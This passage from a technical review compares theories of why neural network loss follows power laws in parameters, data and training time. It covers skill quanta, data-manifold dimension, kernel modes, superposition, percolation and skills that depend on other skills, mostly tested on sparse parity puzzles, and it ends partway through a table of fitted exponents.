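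The exponents for parameters, data and time agree with those of the quantization model. Nam and colleagues add one for computation, which they define as parameters multiplied by training time. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when the model trains just long enough to learn the last skill it has room for. Training time then grows with the number of parameters N as N^(α+1) and computation as N^(α+2), while the loss falls as N^−α, so the exponent for computation is α/(α+2). With α at 0.4 this is 1/6, and halving the loss takes about 5.7 times the parameters and 11.3 times the training time, or 64 times the computation.

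The results also confirm that a finite list of skills distorts the curves. With alpha at 0.1, even 50,000 skills were too few for the loss to follow the predicted power law in training time, and correcting for the missing tail of skills improved the fit.

The skills can also overlap in training without changing the scaling exponents. If every skill starts at a millionth of its target strength, reaching 95% of the target takes about 1.5 times as long as reaching 5%. With alpha at 0.6, the eleventh skill takes only about 1.16 times as long as the tenth to reach 5%, so it is well under way before the tenth is complete. Only the first few skills are learned in clearly separate stages.

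### Predicting when real networks learn each skill

A real network has no built-in skill functions and must learn which positions matter. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues add one constant for each resource and fit these constants to a network that learns a single puzzle with 32 task bits and three hidden positions. The network learned at 1/22 the speed of the simplified model, needed about 800 examples, and used about four hidden units. With the constants fixed, they test whether the model predicts when networks trained on five puzzles will learn each one.

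When alpha is 0.6, the fifth puzzle should take about 13 times as long to learn as the first. With a threshold of 800 examples per puzzle, the first should be fully learned after about 1,350 training examples in total and the fifth after about 17,700. The predicted onsets agreed well with the measured ones as training time, data and width varied. A small transformer trained with alpha at 0.9 also learned the puzzles at times that followed the predicted power law.

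The shapes of the curves matched less well. Real networks took longer to perfect a skill, because several hidden units contributed to it and some of them developed late. With few examples of a skill, they learned less of it than the model predicts, which made the jump sharper. When width was the limit, results varied a lot between runs, and in some networks hidden units went to a rare puzzle ahead of a more common one. This violates the quantization model's assumption that networks learn skills in the same order.

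The fitted constants also cover the hardest part of the problem, finding the three relevant positions among 32, because the solvable model leaves out how gradient descent does this. About twenty examples would nearly always be enough to identify the positions, so the figure of 800 reflects how gradient descent finds them. The same constants work for every puzzle, possibly because common skills develop so much faster than rare ones that a network in effect learns them separately, though Nam and colleagues can only suggest this explanation.

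### Progress that the loss does not show

The solvable model also gives a reason to doubt that a skill is either present or absent. As a skill grows from a millionth of its target strength to 5% of it, the skill becomes 50,000 times stronger, but its loss falls by less than 10%. The loss curve therefore looks flat during this period, even though the parameters are changing throughout.

Barak and colleagues found the same in networks that have to discover the hidden positions. They trained many kinds of network on single sparse parity puzzles with up to 30 bits and four hidden positions, and nearly all showed a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. In a million trials, no run finished far ahead of the rest. This is evidence against the idea that training wanders at random until it finds the answer, because a random search sometimes succeeds almost at once. The time to success also depended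 mostly on a network's starting values and hardly at all on which examples it saw.

Their alternative is that the gradient, averaged over many examples, is slightly larger for the weights on the hidden positions than for the others, even at the start of training. Each step therefore strengthens the right weights a little more than the wrong ones. Barak and colleagues proved this for one kind of starting point and measured gaps of a suitable size in other cases. They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the loss stayed flat.

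The reason is easy to see in an idealized network that multiplies together one sum for each hidden position. If three weights have each reached a tenth of their final value, their product has reached only a thousandth of its final value. For three or more hidden positions, Barak and colleagues prove that as the strings get longer, such a network spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. But two of their designs, wide networks whose units raise their input to a power, improved steadily from the start, so the plateau is not a fixed property of the puzzle.

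A learning curve that starts flat can still be predictable. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) averaged more than 100 runs on a 40-bit parity puzzle and extrapolated the learning curve accurately, even though the loss does not visibly fall for the first few hundred steps.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested whether progress of this kind causes the drop in loss or is only a side effect. Their small transformer read 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It soon learned to copy the first number, but its overall loss stayed high while the share of its attention on the correct positions rose. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave a fresh network the finished attention pattern,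 the rest trained quickly with no real plateau. Giving it other finished parts did not help. In this task, at least, the slow, hidden improvement of attention determines when the loss drops.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for recognizable intermediate results in transformers trained with increasing amounts of computation on ten tasks, including binary addition and several graph searches. On six tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of computation and then fell rapidly. To see what the networks had learned in the flat range, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes detected "quiet features", such as the carry bits in addition, before the loss fell.

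Removing the carry information from a network that could add 16-bit numbers raised its loss from below a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, removing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. Removing other features had less consistent effects. Removing the one that records the next bit of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition but raised the loss on 32-bit addition to 0.79.

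These removals show that the finished networks use such features. They are weaker evidence that the versions present during the plateau led to the drop, because many quiet features again became harder to detect after the drop, and the networks may have switched to other representations. Naidu and colleagues think the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting a few carries right does not prevent a wrong answer. Difficulty also matters, since the task of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum produced no plateau with lists of eight numbers but did with longer lists.

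Hidden progress does not affect the scaling derivation, which depends only on the loss for each skill, but it makes a quantum harder to define. A network can learn to detect carries well before doing so lowers the loss. At that stage, carry detection counts as a quantum if quanta are defined by what the network computes, but not if they are defined by what helps its predictions. The 2023 paper called its hypotheses informal, and Michaud conceded in 2026 that "discreteness" lacks a formal definition. Minniti and colleagues propose a functional definition in which, at any moment, a network either has or has not reliably acquired a quantum, and each input either does or does not require it. "Reliably" still needs a threshold. Michaud and colleagues counted a puzzle as learned when its loss fell below 0.1 bits, whereas Nam and colleagues dated a skill's emergence to when it reached 5% of its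 target strength. With any such threshold, even a gradual improvement has a definite moment of acquisition, so a step in the record of learned skills does not by itself show that the learning was sudden.

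## The second view: scaling refines one approximation

Several theories explain smooth scaling without referring to a network's individual skills. They treat the network as an approximation to one large function, and a bigger network as a slightly better approximation nearly everywhere. The average loss falls smoothly because the loss on each prediction does, so these theories don't have to assume a long list of jumps with the right frequencies.

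### Cutting a surface into smaller pieces

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from a textbook argument. Take a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1, and cut its domain into N small cubes with sides of length s. Since N = s^−d, the sides have length N^(−1/d). If the approximation is a constant within each cube, its error is at most proportional to s, and the squared error to s². If the approximation can also tilt to follow the local slope, it misses only the curvature. The error is then proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, so

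$$L\propto s^4=N^{-4/d}.$$

Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of tilted flat pieces, and with N parameters it can adjust only about N of them independently. Sharma and Kaplan therefore expect a parameter exponent of about 4/d. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because the extra loss from slightly wrong probabilities grows with the square of the error.

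For real data, d is the number of independent directions in which inputs vary in ways that matter for the task, not the number of values in each input. A network's inputs may lie on a surface, usually called the data manifold, that has a much lower dimension than the space around it. A wire coiled through a room is similarly one-dimensional, although locating a point in the room takes three numbers.

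The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models implies 4/0.076, or about 53, dimensions. In 53 dimensions, multiplying the parameters by 100,000 shortens the sides of the pieces by only about 20%. This small change in resolution would explain why the power law holds over a wide range of model sizes.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring patterns of activity in the students' last hidden layer, and the estimate closely matched four divided by the exponent. When they raised the error to a power p other than 2, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the derivation predicts. A small image classifier also fitted the formula well.

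The theory fitted language models less well. Their exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the estimate from a small GPT-2 model was above 90, and the method tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20. This doesn't contradict the theory, which strictly predicts only that the exponent is at least 4/d, because some functions are easier to approximate than a generic one. However, the 0.076 came from a fit without a floor on the loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports a reanalysis that included a floor and found an exponent of 0.35, which implies a dimension of only about 11 and widens the gap. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, Sharma and Kaplan found about 7 dimensions, and they concluded that one number may not describe text well.

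They also found an exception that brings the theory closer to the first view. They added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The dimension of the combined surface was roughly the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone, because a student can learn the parts separately. A task made of many independent parts could therefore scale according to its hardest part, with each part still improving gradually.

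Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extend the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). The distance from a new input to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be about 4/d. When they merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories, the data exponent did not change, but it changed considerably when they added noise to the images of a similar dataset. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the shape of the input data than on the distinctions a network has to draw. However, the exponent matched the measured dimension much less clearly on standard image datasets than in teacher-student experiments.

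Researchers still use the formula in reverse, to infer the dimension from the exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 for its models of molecules and infers a low-dimensional surface, whose dimension would be about 7 if the formula's numerator is 4. This inference relies on the theory, so it can't test the theory without a separate measurement of the dimension.

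### Sums over modes

A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar training examples, using a function called the kernel to score similarity. Very wide networks trained in a certain way behave like kernel methods, so their learning curves can be calculated. Any function can be written as a sum of the kernel's modes, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Each mode has an eigenvalue that measures how readily the method learns it. Broad, smooth patterns usually have larger eigenvalues than patterns that vary rapidly.

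Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, showed that the total error is a sum of separate errors, one for each mode. Rearranged, their approximate formula for mode i after D examples is

$$E_i(D)=c_D\,\frac{E_i(0)}{\left(1+\lambda_i/\kappa_D\right)^2},$$

where λ_i is the eigenvalue. The quantities c_D and κ_D depend on the amount of data but are the same for every mode, and κ_D falls as data increase. Modes with eigenvalues far above κ_D have almost no error left, while those far below have barely begun to improve.

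Bahri and colleagues find that if the eigenvalues fall as i^−(1+α), the loss after D examples is roughly proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues beyond the D-th. This is the same tail sum as in the quanta derivation, and it makes the loss proportional to D^−α. In both theories, the loss follows a power law because the sizes of the pieces do, and the network learns the largest pieces first.

In kernel theory, D examples determine about D modes, because every example carries some information about every mode. In the quanta theory, a rare quantum appears in only a few examples, so a network learns only roughly D^(1/(1+α)) quanta from D examples. Kernel theory therefore predicts equal exponents for parameters and data, α_N = α_D = α, while the quanta theory predicts α_D = α/(1+α).

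Modes also improve gradually. With α at 0.1, the formula implies that the error of one mode falls from 90% to 10% of its early value as the data grow about 29-fold. The comparable change for a quantum with a threshold of 100 examples took only a 1.3-fold increase in data. A mode is also a pattern spread over the inputs, and in general each prediction is a sum over all the modes, whereas a quantum is a skill that only some predictions need.

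The power law also has a different origin in this view, one that doesn't require some tasks to be rarer than others. Bahri and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface must fall at least as fast as i^−(1+t/d), where i is the eigenvalue's rank and t measures the kernel's smoothness. If they fall at exactly this rate, the exponent α is t/d, which again depends on the dimension of the surface.

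Gradual learning can still produce visible stages in a learning curve, so such a stage does not prove that there is a discrete skill. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with d very large, large groups of modes share one eigenvalue. Bordelon and colleagues found that the method learns each group in a distinct stage. It learns linear patterns from roughly d examples and quadratic ones from roughly d².

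The main weakness of the kernel account is that it fixes the modes before training, whereas real networks learn their features during training. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones, so the theory leaves out part of the benefit of scale.

### More features than dimensions

In another account, the network still represents separate features, but none of them has to be missing. A layer of width m represents each input with m numbers, so it has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. The network can represent more than m features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also produces a faint false signal for others.

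Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct it. Each feature is active with its own probability. They could increase or decrease superposition by changing how training controls the size of the weights.

With little superposition, the network represents roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest. The loss is the combined frequency of the dropped features, which falls as m^−α if the k-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). Liu and colleagues note that the skill-based theories give the same result.

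With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. When many directions share a layer's m dimensions as evenly as possible, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. In the experiments, this held whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or fell linearly. With little superposition, only the power-law frequencies produced a power law in the loss.

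The 1/m law needs some structure in the data. There must be far more features than dimensions, and superposition works best when few features are active at once. The feature frequencies also can't be too unequal. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps small, so features beyond that number interfere more. Liu and colleagues found that their experiments fit a rule in which the exponent for width is the larger of 1 and 2α, so the 1/m law holds until α exceeds about 0.5. They could explain the rule's two extremes but did not derive it.

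They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Token frequencies fall roughly as 1/k, well within the range where the rule gives an exponent of 1. In the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token, the squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of width, because wider models are usually deeper too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that measurements on the output layer support an interpretation of that layer but don't identify what drives loss scaling in the rest of the network.

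In a later synthesis, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu adds terms for depth ℓ and training time τ:

$$L=L_0+\frac{c_m}{m}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell}+\frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} .$$

The depth term comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), which concludes that most layers do similar work and that averaging across them reduces error, as averaging repeated measurements does. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives the time term from softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. When one token is almost certain to come next, the network has to keep raising that token's score, but the gradient shrinks as the probability nears 1. The result applies to an intermediate stage of training. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent for softmax functions inside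 attention heads.

The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ. If developers increase width and depth in proportion, N grows as m³, so the width and depth terms both fall as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to those from the large 2022 study, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Liu fitted the three terms to about 200 of that study's lowest-loss results and obtained exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data.

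The theory had fixed the exponents for width and training time in advance, so the agreement on those two is impressive. For depth, it allowed an exponent of either 1, if the layers average out errors, or 3, if they follow a smooth process in small steps, and Liu used the fit to choose between them. The fit has seven adjustable constants, and adding the terms is a heuristic choice. The data exponent misses 1/3 by about three standard errors. Liu attributes this to the data being only roughly proportional to training time, and a direct fit to training time in the Pythia models came closer to 1/3.

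Liu concludes that the exponents come from the architecture and from broad properties of language, such as how predictable the next token usually is, and that the data need not contain a power law. In this view, the skill-based explanation is correct for linear models trained with squared error, which can hold a limited number of features and learn them in order. A language model would instead hold all its features at once in compressed form, and they would interfere with each other less as the model grew.

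### Random links between data points

Both views take the structure of the data as given. Brill (2024) tries to derive that structure in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* and obtains a model that contains both views.

Brill models every possible input as a point on a high-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer at both. Writing a sonnet and choosing a chess move need different rules, so inputs for these two tasks would usually belong to separate clusters of linked points. A general-purpose learner has no built-in knowledge of the task, so its input format is unrelated to the structure of the world. Brill therefore treats the links as random, each present with probability p.

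Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, describes what happens as p rises. Below a critical value, all clusters are finite. Above it, one cluster spans the whole grid and soon contains most of the linked points. Brill identifies the separate clusters with quanta, since each needs its own rule, and the spanning cluster with Sharma and Kaplan's surface. At the critical value, cluster sizes follow a power law.

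In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2). The probability that a random point lies in a cluster of size s is then proportional to s^(−3/2), and the probability that it lies in a cluster at least that large is proportional to s^(−1/2). Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to the second probability, so its size is proportional to k^(−2). Learning a cluster reduces the loss in proportion to its size, so α + 1 = 2 and α = 1.

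The step from chance to rank is questionable. If one counts each cluster once, the number of size s or larger falls as s^(−3/2), so the k-th largest has a size proportional to k^(−2/3). This declines too slowly for the quanta formula, which needs a power above 1. Brill's value does follow if one collects clusters by picking random points, which favours large clusters. Brill generated the test data this way, so the tests can't confirm that α is 1 for a whole dataset.

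Learning a cluster also takes resources, because the network must approximate the function on it. At the threshold each cluster is a fractal, a shape with similar structure at every scale, and its dimension D is 4. If n units of capacity go to one cluster, its error falls as n^(−c/D), where c is 2 for constant pieces and 4 for tilted ones, as in Sharma and Kaplan's argument. (D stands for dimension here, not for the amount of data.)

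Some of the total loss comes from clusters the network hasn't reached and some from coarse approximation within clusters it has. The part that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates, so apart from borderline cases

$$\alpha_N=\min\!\left(\alpha,\frac{c}{D}\right),\qquad \alpha_D=\min\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},\frac{c}{D}\right).$$

If c/D is large, the network learns each cluster quickly and the quanta exponents appear. If c/D is small, even the largest clusters remain poorly approximated and the surface exponent appears. With α = 1, D = 4 and c = 4, c/D is 1, which is the borderline for model size, while data scaling should follow the quanta law with an exponent of 1/2. Well above the threshold there is only one surface, whose dimension can approach that of the whole grid, and learning becomes extremely slow. Brill suggests that people choose tasks that are both useful and learnable,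 which would favour data near the threshold, but the model has no mechanism that puts data there.

Brill tested these laws on simulated clusters of 300 to 30 million points, with target values that drifted randomly from each point to its neighbours. The learner was an adapted nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the closest training point. Over 50 random repetitions, the curves for model size and data matched the predictions well. Of 2,000 random ways to divide the capacity among the clusters, the best also agreed with the predicted division.

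The tests favoured the theory in other ways. The learner was told which cluster each point belonged to, whereas a network has to work that out, and Brill fitted a separate scale factor to each cluster. A nearest-neighbour method has c = 2, so c/D was 1/2. At that value, coarse approximation determines the exponent for model size, and the two effects give the same exponent for data. The tests therefore did not cover the case in which missing clusters alone determine the exponent.

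In a later paper, *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2025) describes the features a network might learn from such data. Some identify an input's cluster, and others locate the input within it. Near or below the threshold, a network should need many of both. Far above it, there are no clusters to tell apart, so the network should need many locating features and no identifying ones. Clusters contain smaller clusters, so Brill suggests thinking of the features as a tree. A larger network could then split a skill that a smaller one represents as a single unit, which conflicts with the idea of an indivisible quantum.

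Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, made the tree explicit and trained neural networks on the data. They gave every cluster and subcluster a hidden value, and set each point's target to a scaled sum of the values above it in the tree. On 2 million points in many clusters, with the smallest clusters not yet removed, the network explained 88% of the variation in the targets, compared with 86% for a nearest-neighbour method and 39% for a linear method. Linear probes recovered the hidden values more accurately from the network's activity than from the raw input. However, the layers showed no progression from coarse clusters to fine ones, and they didn't measure how loss scales.

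### Where the predictions differ

The most direct way to compare the two views is to track the loss on a single token across models of increasing size. If skills come in quanta and the token depends on only one, its loss should stay flat, drop once and stay low. If scale refines one approximation, the loss should usually fall a little with each increase in size. The test has to use the loss itself, because pass-or-fail scores can make gradual progress look abrupt. It also has to use tokens that depend on a single quantum, since a token that draws on many would improve gradually under either view.

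The quanta theory also predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, by an amount that α fixes, while the surface and kernel theories predict that the two are equal. Changing how often each skill appears in the training data, without changing the skills themselves, should shift both quanta exponents but leave Liu's width exponent at 1 until the frequencies become very unequal. If the width exponent did change with the frequencies, that would be evidence against strong superposition.

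The two views also differ on whether a small network contains rare skills. In the quantum model, a quantum far down the sequence should be absent, whereas strong superposition implies that the feature is present but noisy. A faint trace of a rare skill would be only weak evidence for superposition, because networks in the parity experiments also built up skills long before their loss fell.

In the toy tests of Brill's model, the loss on a cluster stayed at the level of guessing until the learner had a minimum number of examples, then fell as the inverse square root of the amount of data. Cutting the loss to a tenth of the guessing level took about 100 times that minimum. A real ability that followed this curve would start improving at a definite point, then improve slowly as the data grew a hundredfold.

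## The third view: skills depend on other skills

Several theories keep the quanta model's separate skills but drop its assumption that networks learn them independently. One skill can depend on another because it uses the other as a part. Skills can also delay each other during training even when they have nothing in common.

### Skills that take turns

In *Physics of Skill Learning* (January 2025), Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two unrelated parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. Under the 1/p_k rule, the rarer puzzle should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to make rapid progress on the rarer puzzle just as it finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

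They trace it to the training method. With plain gradient descent, a skill that is ten times rarer produces a gradient a tenth as large, so it changes the parameters a tenth as much per step. Adam rescales the steps so that small gradients can still produce sizeable changes. The extreme case is sign gradient descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only for direction. Until the common skill is complete, its gradient outweighs the rare skill's at almost every parameter and so determines almost every direction. Once the common skill is complete, its gradient vanishes and the rare skill gets full-sized steps, however rare it is. In a simplified simulation with two skills, the time to learn the rarer one grew roughly as 1/p with plain gradient descent. With sign gradient descent it levelled off at twice the time for the common skill, and Adam came in between.

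The Domino model takes this to its limit. Each skill is so much more common than the next that the network learns them strictly one at a time, and each takes the same number of steps, t₀. After S steps, the network has therefore learned n = S/t₀ skills. For parameters, the model keeps the quanta assumption that each skill takes up a fixed amount of room, so n is also proportional to N when parameters are the limit. The reducible loss is the combined frequency of the missing skills, which is proportional to n^−α, so

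$$\alpha_S=\alpha_N=\alpha .$$

*Physics of Skill Learning* writes the frequencies as k^−α, so its α is larger by one than the α used here. The exponent for training time is smaller in the quanta model, at α/(1+α), than in the Domino model because rarer skills take longer to learn. With α at 0.4, halving the reducible loss takes 11.3 times as many steps in the quanta model but only 5.7 times as many in the Domino model.

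Strict turn-taking fits badly with a power law, under which neighbouring skills far down the list are almost equally common. But the exponent doesn't need it. In the more general Resource model, u_k is the part of skill k that the network has yet to learn, and

$$\frac{du_k}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0}.$$

The skills share a fixed amount of progress per step, η, in proportion to their gradients, p_k u_k. The constant N₀ represents wasted progress. If N₀ is zero, adding up the equations for all skills shows that the total unlearned part falls by exactly η per step, whatever the frequencies. The number of skills learned still grows in proportion to S, even if many are being learned at once.

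With any waste, this holds only for a time, because the sum in the denominator shrinks as the network learns. Once the sum is far below N₀, each skill progresses at a rate proportional to its own frequency, which is the 1/p_k rule again. The equation therefore implies that the slope drifts from α towards α/(1+α) late in training. In the simulations, N₀ was smaller at lower learning rates, so the drift should be delayed when developers lower the learning rate during training, as they usually do. In multitask sparse parity, the better settings of Adam mostly gave exponents between the two values. Michaud and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.45 with α at 0.4, which is closer to the Domino model's 0.4 than to the quanta model's 0.29.

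Nam and colleagues interpret sequential learning as a reason why skills behave as if they were independent. This is almost the opposite of the Domino model, in which one skill's wait for another is itself an interaction. In both accounts, skills are learned in the same order, starting with the most common.

### Puzzles made of other puzzles

Prerequisites can change the order in which a network learns skills, as well as the timing. Another experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* used three equally frequent puzzles, which asked for the parity of positions 1 and 2, of positions 3 and 4, and of all four positions. The network started to improve on the third puzzle right after it had mastered the other two. When the third puzzle used positions 5 to 8 instead, it was just as hard in itself but took much longer to learn. Difficulty alone, in the form of the weaker initial gradients of four-bit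 parities compared with two-bit ones, therefore can't explain the timing, and the network must have drawn on the two smaller puzzles in some way.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark turned this into a general task, compositional multitask sparse parity. Unlike in multitask sparse parity, no two puzzles share a position, and several control bits can be on at once. When several are on, the answer is the parity of all the positions those puzzles use. For example, if puzzle 1 uses positions 2, 4 and 7 and puzzle 2 uses positions 1, 5 and 8, the answer when both control bits are on is the parity of all six positions.

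The main experiment used four basic puzzles, each depending on four of 64 positions, and one composite puzzle that depended on all 16 of those positions. Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the five puzzles, 27 learned the composite puzzle within 2 billion examples, most of them within the first 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the composite puzzle, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though all their examples were of that puzzle, compared with one in five in the mixture.

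This result is hard to reconcile with independent skills. In the quanta derivation, how quickly a skill is learned depends on how many examples use it, so filling four fifths of the data with other puzzles should have made the composite puzzle take five times as long to learn. Instead, the network learned the composite puzzle only when the other puzzles were included. A likely reason is that the network first learns the parities of the four basic puzzles and then needs only the parity of those four results. There are 635,376 ways to choose a basic puzzle's four positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose the composite puzzle's 16.

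Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite puzzle much faster than networks with one, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded. This is what one would expect if later layers combine the results of earlier ones. But the networks with one hidden layer also did better with the mixture than with the composite puzzle alone. They have no second hidden layer to combine results, so combining results across layers can't fully explain why the mixture helps.

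Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that such effects may help explain why broadly trained models do so well at narrow tasks. They also call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that narrow training works in many fields. They give the example of self-driving cars, which don't need to learn from a large body of text first.

### Difficulty that depends on what is already there

Minniti and colleagues (September 2026) build prerequisites into the quanta theory itself. Their rule for the time to learn a quantum, difficulty divided by use frequency, becomes

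$$T_q(I)\propto\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q},$$

where I is the set of quanta that the network already has. They call κ_q(I) the conditional complexity of quantum q. It has two components: how far the parameters still have to move before the quantum works reliably, and how strongly the gradient pushes them that way on the examples that need it. Both can change when the network learns something else. Computing the eighth power of a number from scratch is hard, for example, but easy for a network that can square, since it only has to square three times.

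The order of learning then depends on the ratio of a quantum's conditional complexity to its frequency. A quantum that helps one prediction in 100, and has a conditional complexity of 2 because its parts are already in place, takes 200 units of time to learn. A quantum that is five times as common but has a complexity of 50 takes 1,000, so the network learns the rarer one first. If the rarer quantum's parts had been missing, the network would have learned it second.

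One quantum is a prerequisite of another if the network can't learn the second at all until it has learned the first. These relations form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Among the quanta whose prerequisites it already has, the network next learns the one with the highest ratio of use frequency to conditional complexity.

This structure also offers a reason for the power law that Michaud and colleagues had simply assumed. In language, a few routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, are useful almost everywhere. More specialized skills, such as fixing a loop in a program that runs once too often, build on them. There are many more of these, and each is rarer. Let W(d) be the number of quanta down to depth d in the partial order, and p(d) the typical use frequency at that depth. A quantum at depth d has a rank of about k = W(d). If the logarithm of p(d) falls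 1+α times as fast as the logarithm of W(d) rises, then

$$p(d)\propto W(d)^{-(1+\alpha)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)} .$$

The rest of the derivation is unchanged. In a tree where every quantum has ρ children and each child is β times rarer than its parent, W grows as ρ^d and p shrinks as β^−d, so 1+α = log β/log ρ. With two children per quantum and β at 2.3, α is about 0.2. If every use of a child is also a use of its parent, and no prediction uses two children at once, the children's frequencies can't add up to more than the parent's, so α can't be negative. A small α means that most uses of a skill are also uses of a more specialized skill. The share is ρ^−α, or 87% with two children and α at 0.2. With the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models, it would be 94%.

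How much this explains is debatable. The number of quanta and their frequency don't have to follow power laws in depth, but the rates at which they change with depth must stay in the same proportion over the whole range. A regular tree guarantees this, but nobody has mapped the prerequisites behind language well enough to say whether they look like one. Minniti and colleagues also allow conditional complexity to affect the order of learning but leave it out of the scaling formula, which still ranks quanta by frequency and counts each missing quantum about equally.

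### Tests with nested puzzles

To test the theory, Minniti and colleagues arranged parity puzzles in trees. Each puzzle has a local parity, computed from two positions in the input string. At the root of a tree, the answer is the local parity. Elsewhere, the answer is the NAND (0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise) of the local parity and the parent's answer. Combining them by parity instead would turn each answer into one larger parity, and the order of the steps would no longer matter. In training, the network receives only the string, a label for the puzzle and the correct answer. This data doesn't include the tree structure, and the network doesn't have to use that structure to solve the puzzles.

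The comparison case used the 64 separate puzzles described earlier. In repeat runs with new starting values or a new assignment of frequencies to puzzles, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time weakened from −0.80 to between −0.63 and −0.77. So frequency does not fully determine learning order, even among puzzles of the same size that don't build on each other.

Nesting adds intermediate steps to the loss curves. If a network can compute neither input of a NAND, its best prediction gives the answer 1 a probability of 3/4, for a loss of 0.81 bits. If it can compute one input, that input determines the answer when it is 0 but leaves both answers equally likely when it is 1, so the average loss is half a bit. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 such puzzles, each of which combined a part of its own with a part shared by eight puzzles. On the puzzle they highlight,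 the network had learned the unshared part by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared part. This was one puzzle in one run, but it shows that the loss on a prediction that needs two quanta can fall in two sharp drops, so far apart that a researcher who expected only one could mistake the first for the end of learning.

In a tree of 60 puzzles, learning time scaled as use frequency to the power −0.98, very close to the 1/p_k rule. Each extra level of depth added only about 14% to learning time, so a puzzle five levels down took about twice as long as an equally common one at the root. Minniti and colleagues describe this as a soft effect of depth, much weaker than a strict prerequisite.

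A two-level experiment shows this more clearly. It varied how often child puzzles appeared in the data relative to parent puzzles, and left the puzzles unchanged. When children were 1.1 times as frequent as parents, the network learned the parent first in all 96 parent-child pairs, pooled over three runs. When children were twice as frequent, it learned the child first in 7 of the 96 pairs, and when they were five times as frequent, it did so in 73. The network can therefore learn a child without first learning its parent if the child is common enough. This means that the partial order in the theory is a property of a network training on particular data, and can't be inferred from the task alone.

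They also compared the fitted exponents with the predicted ones. They trained networks of ten widths on 504 nested puzzles to study parameter scaling, and followed one wide network for each value of alpha on 4,088 puzzles to study data scaling.

| Alpha (predicted parameter exponent) | Fitted parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent | Earlier half of the fit | Later half |
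|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

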